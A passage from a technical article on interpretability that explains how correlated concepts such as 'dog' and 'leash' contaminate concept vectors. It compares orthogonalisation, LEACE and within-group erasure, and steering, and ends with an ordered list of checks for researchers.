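The first term measures how well the vectors describe the activations. The rows of C are the concept vectors, so CCᵀ is the table of their cosine similarities. This table would equal I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, if the vectors were all at right angles to each other. The second term penalises every nonzero cosine between two different concept vectors, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Another setting can give chosen pairs of concepts more weight.

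They tested this on two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, using two datasets. CelebA contains celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. FunnyBirds contains synthetic birds, and they paired each type of beak with a particular type of tail 70% of the time. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were at or near right angles to each other in every case, and average AUROC was only slightly lower. AUROC changed more for individual concepts. On CelebA with VGG16, it rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". With a very large α, AUROC dropped sharply because training then mostly pushes the vectors toward right angles, regardless of what they detect.

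A preserved AUROC is weak evidence that the vectors improved, because a leash detector can also score well on correlated data. The steering results are more informative. Beards, moustaches and neckties often appear together in CelebA, mostly on men. Adding the original "necktie" vector to an image generator's activations also gave the people in the pictures moustaches and glasses. The orthogonal vector added the necktie and changed the rest of the picture much less. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often each side effect occurred.

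Their final experiment measured side effects on accuracy. They stamped a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and often added a white box to the stamped images. A classifier for blond hair learned to rely on the stamp, so it did badly when every test image had one. Subtracting the original "timestamp" vector from the activations helped slightly on those images but substantially lowered accuracy on clean ones. Subtracting the orthogonal vector instead let the classifier do well on both.

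The likely reason is that timestamps and blond hair often occur together. If 15% of the people are blond, 93% of stamped images show blond hair, compared with 10% of the rest. A difference of means for "timestamp" would then include more than 0.8 of the blond-hair direction, and subtracting it would remove the blond-hair signal that the classifier has to detect. "Blond hair" was one of the 40 original concepts, so the penalty could push the timestamp vector away from it.

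### Why right angles do not identify a concept

The penalty is zero for any set of vectors at right angles to each other, even if the vectors are wrong. The table shows three ways to orthogonalise the contaminated dog and leash vectors, ignoring their lengths.

| Procedure | "Dog" vector | "Leash" vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (difference of means) | **u** + 0.8**v** | **v** + 0.8**u** | 0.98 |
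| Symmetric | **u** | **v** | 0 |
| Sequential, dog first | **u** + 0.8**v** | **v** − 0.8**u** | 0 |
| Sequential, leash first | **u** − 0.8**v** | **v** + 0.8**u** | 0 |

Symmetric orthogonalisation turns both vectors by the same angle until they are perpendicular. In this example, it recovers the model's directions exactly. The sequential method keeps the first vector and subtracts its component from the second. If the dog vector comes first, it stays as mixed as before, and steering with the new leash vector would remove dogs. The last three rows have the same orthogonality score.

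The symmetric method succeeds in this example because each vector contains the same amount of the other concept. Suppose instead that 500 of 1,000 images show dogs and only 50 show leashes, all of them on dogs. The difference of means for "dog" is **u** + 0.1**v**, which is nearly correct, while the one for "leash" is **v** + 0.53**u**. After scaling both to the same length, symmetric orthogonalisation gives **u** − 0.19**v** and **v** + 0.19**u**. This improves the leash vector but makes the dog vector worse. The regression would recover both directions, since it uses the observed proportions and doesn't assume any angle between them.

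The model's own directions may not be at right angles either. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, point out that a space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. Erogullari and colleagues had far fewer concepts than dimensions, so the directions could all be perpendicular, but the model may not represent the concepts that way.

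Some overlap between the vectors of related concepts may be desirable. Raman and colleagues argue that the vector for "yellow head" should be closer to "yellow neck" than to "green tail". This is reasonable for concepts that share a colour, but they measure similarity by how often concepts occur together, and by that standard "dog" and "leash" should be similar too. In one of their tests, every digit had its own colour, and concept activation vectors matched all ten digits to the right colours. Each digit and its colour labelled exactly the same images, so this match, like the one between "red" and "triangle", is little evidence about the model. A high cosine on balanced data is much better evidence that two concepts are related inside the model, and in that case forcing their vectors apart would misdescribe the model.

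### Erasing a concept to see whether it matters

A researcher can delete a concept from a network's activations and observe what changes, instead of looking for a vector that represents only that concept. One such test is amnesic probing, which Kumar and colleagues' results undermined. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They deleted properties of words from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT could still predict the words.

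Deleting fine-grained parts of speech reduced the model's accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. This required deleting 585 directions, and deleting 585 random directions reduced accuracy to 56.5%. A probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet deleting that property did not reduce the model's accuracy.

Because deleting a property might also remove correlated ones, Elazar and colleagues ran a control in which they supplied the correct value of the deleted property and retrained the output layer. If performance recovered, they took the loss of that property to be enough to explain the damage. This control could miss the loss of a correlated concept. If a deletion aimed at "leash" also removed "dog", supplying the leash label would restore most of the lost information, because the label alone predicts dogs with 90%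 accuracy.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a more economical eraser. It rests on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the mean activation is the same for every value of the concept. Many transformations achieve this, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least on average. For a yes-or-no concept, it is

**a** − **c** × **w**·(**a** − **m**) / (**w**·**c**),

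where **m** is the mean activation, **c** is the covariance of the activations with the label, and **w** = Σ⁻¹**c** contains the least-squares probe's weights. In the terms used earlier, LEACE reads the concept with a filter and subtracts it along the pattern.

The choice of eraser can change the conclusion. In the *LEACE* paper's repeat of the part-of-speech test on BERT, the older method removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11. In the same paper, erasing parts of speech at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with a cruder eraser. The cruder eraser would therefore have made the model seem much more dependent on parts of speech.

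### What erasing "leash" takes from "dog"

Even the smallest possible edit removes part of a correlated concept. In the noiseless example with a thousand photographs, the leash filter is **v**, but the leash pattern is **v** + 0.8**u**. LEACE therefore subtracts 0.8 from the reading on the dog axis whenever there is a leash. The table gives this reading, leaving out a constant.

| Image | Before | After LEACE | After erasing within groups |
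|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with leash | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Dog alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leash alone | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After LEACE, images with and without leashes have the same average on the dog axis, 0.1, as intended. But the variance along that axis has fallen by 64%, the square of the correlation. The gap between the two most common kinds of image has shrunk from 1 to 0.2, so a little noise would now make them hard to tell apart. A drop in the model's accuracy on dogs would therefore not show that it had been using leashes.

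Anyone who knows that an image contains a dog can also still detect the leash, because a leash lowers the reading by 0.8 among dog images. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that if two concepts are correlated and a linear signal for one of them survives, the other cannot be linearly undetectable both in the whole dataset and within each group. They therefore erase the second concept only within the groups, which here means among dog images and separately among other images. This leaves the dog axis intact, and the leash axis keeps only what the presence of a dog predicts.

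They tested both versions on chest X-rays in which 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUROCs. In the second row, the classifier is also given the diagnosis.

| | Original | LEACE | Erased within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Chest tube, given the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

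Standard LEACE reduced accuracy on the diagnosis far more than erasing within groups did, and it hid the tube no better. Erasing within groups requires labels and enough examples where one concept appears without the other. Only about 100 training images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and the protection was weaker in that group.

Neither version removed all information about the tube, because both only prevent linear classifiers from detecting it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the same weakness in earlier linear methods. This weakness matters for interpretability because a model's later layers are nonlinear and may still use information that a linear probe can no longer find.

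*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a requirement to LEACE that the covariance between the activations and a second concept stay the same. In the example, this multiplies the remaining dog signal by 2.8, but an image with a leash still gets a lower reading than one without. The researchers prove that a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions with either method, but theirs can help when the later layers are fixed. In Llama 2 7B, they erased stereotypes about which jobs men do while trying to keep factual gender, as in "waitress". The effect of factual gender on the odds of "he" over "she" was originally 15.7. LEACE reduced it to 12.1, and their method raised it to 24.3.

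*MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) restricts erasure to directions in which natural activations vary and finds that this preserves other information better. This restriction would probably help less with separating dogs from leashes, since both vary naturally.

### What an intervention can establish

Editing the input can show whether a concept itself affects a model's answer, which correlations cannot. If someone removes the leash from a photograph and changes nothing else, any change in the answer is due to the leash, however often dogs and leashes occur together in the data. Goyal and colleagues used this approach when they recoloured the bars and found that colour had no effect. Changing nothing else is difficult, since an edited photograph may contain visible seams or a new object.

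Steering also establishes a cause, but it shows only that adding the vector changes the output, not that the concept the vector is named after is responsible. Suppose one model's "dog" output depends only on dogs and another's depends only on leashes. Adding the "dog" vector, **u** + 0.8**v**, raises the first model's output by 1 and the second's by 0.8, so steering appears to succeed in both. Adding the leash vector instead raises the outputs by 0.8 and 1, so comparing the effects of the two vectors identifies the model. This works only because the proportions of **u** and **v** in each vector are known.

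Gao and colleagues prove that when a model has more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference vector. For instance, if **u** represents "dog" and **v** represents "leash", then **u** + 0.8**v** could be a mixture of the two, or it could be a third concept, such as "going for a walk", that happens to lie in that direction. Erasing a concept by steering can also remove correlated concepts, because *MidSteer* (2026) shows that removing an activation's component along a steering vector is a special case of LEACE.

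Researchers should therefore measure several outcomes at once, as in the sentence experiments where steering one concept moved many others. *Stories in Space* (2026) measured such side effects within groups of concepts, including emotions and genres. It notes that animals and magic are loosely correlated in its stories, because many of the animals can talk. A researcher who steered towards "animal" and measured only animals would miss any added magic.

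Some recent measures would miss this problem. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) has a language model name the most prominent concept that steering adds to each response, and treats a vector as purer if the names are similar across instructions. A vector that always adds a dog on a leash would score well. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures unwanted changes on 50 unrelated prompts. This is a good test of general damage, but it could miss an added leash, which is most likely to appear in text about dogs.

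### How reliable steering vectors are

Failed steering is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, five kinds of factual concept were decodable at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at that layer had no effect because the concepts were not aligned with the model's output.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions. Seven ways of writing the prompts produced vectors that had distinct directions but worked about equally well, so successful steering is weak evidence that a researcher has found the one correct direction for a behaviour.

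In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found a similar pattern across six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the two classes. It had a 0.76 correlation with the strength of steering. In artificial data with a known target direction, the ratio also had a 0.91 rank correlation with how closely the fitted vector matched that direction.

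However, the other features in the artificial data varied independently of the target, so none of them could be a confound like the leash. Suppose noise adds a variance of 1 to each class. The ratio is then 1.64/2.18 = 0.75 in the thousand photographs and 1/2.5 = 0.40 in a balanced dataset, although only the balanced data give the right vector. A high ratio may therefore predict a strong steering effect, but it cannot rule out that part of the effect comes from a confound.

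Gao and colleagues are more pessimistic about predicting how individual inputs respond to steering. Across 100 concepts, they found that inputs with similar difference vectors did not respond more similarly (a correlation of −0.03). This is compatible with the other two studies, which predict differences between whole datasets, because an average effect can be predictable even if the response of a single input is not.

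### An order of checks

The checks below are ordered so that those that take the least work come first. If a vector fails the fourth check, it is better to return to the third than to go on to steering.

1. Count the four combinations of the concept and each likely companion before fitting anything.
2. Set aside mismatched examples for testing, and find or generate more if there are few. With five of each kind, the AUROC of a guessing probe has a standard error of about 0.19. With 100 of each, it is 0.04.
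3. Fit the vector on the data as they are, then again with the companion balanced or included in a regression. A large change points to the probe dataset. If the two concepts' vectors remain similar after balancing, the model probably represents them similarly.
4. Compare the probe's scores on all four combinations. Look for a shift when the companion appears, even if the AUROC is perfect.
5. Edit the input, removing the leash from some dog photographs and the dog from others. The change in the model's answer shows what the model uses, and the change in the probe's score shows what the probe detects.
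6. Steer at several strengths and measure the concept, its companion and a few concepts that should not change. Record individual responses as well as the average, and compare them with the effects of the companion's vector and of random vectors of the same length.
7. If the model's use of the companion is still in doubt, erase the companion within each group and repeat the measurements. Use a nonlinear classifier to check how much of it remains.
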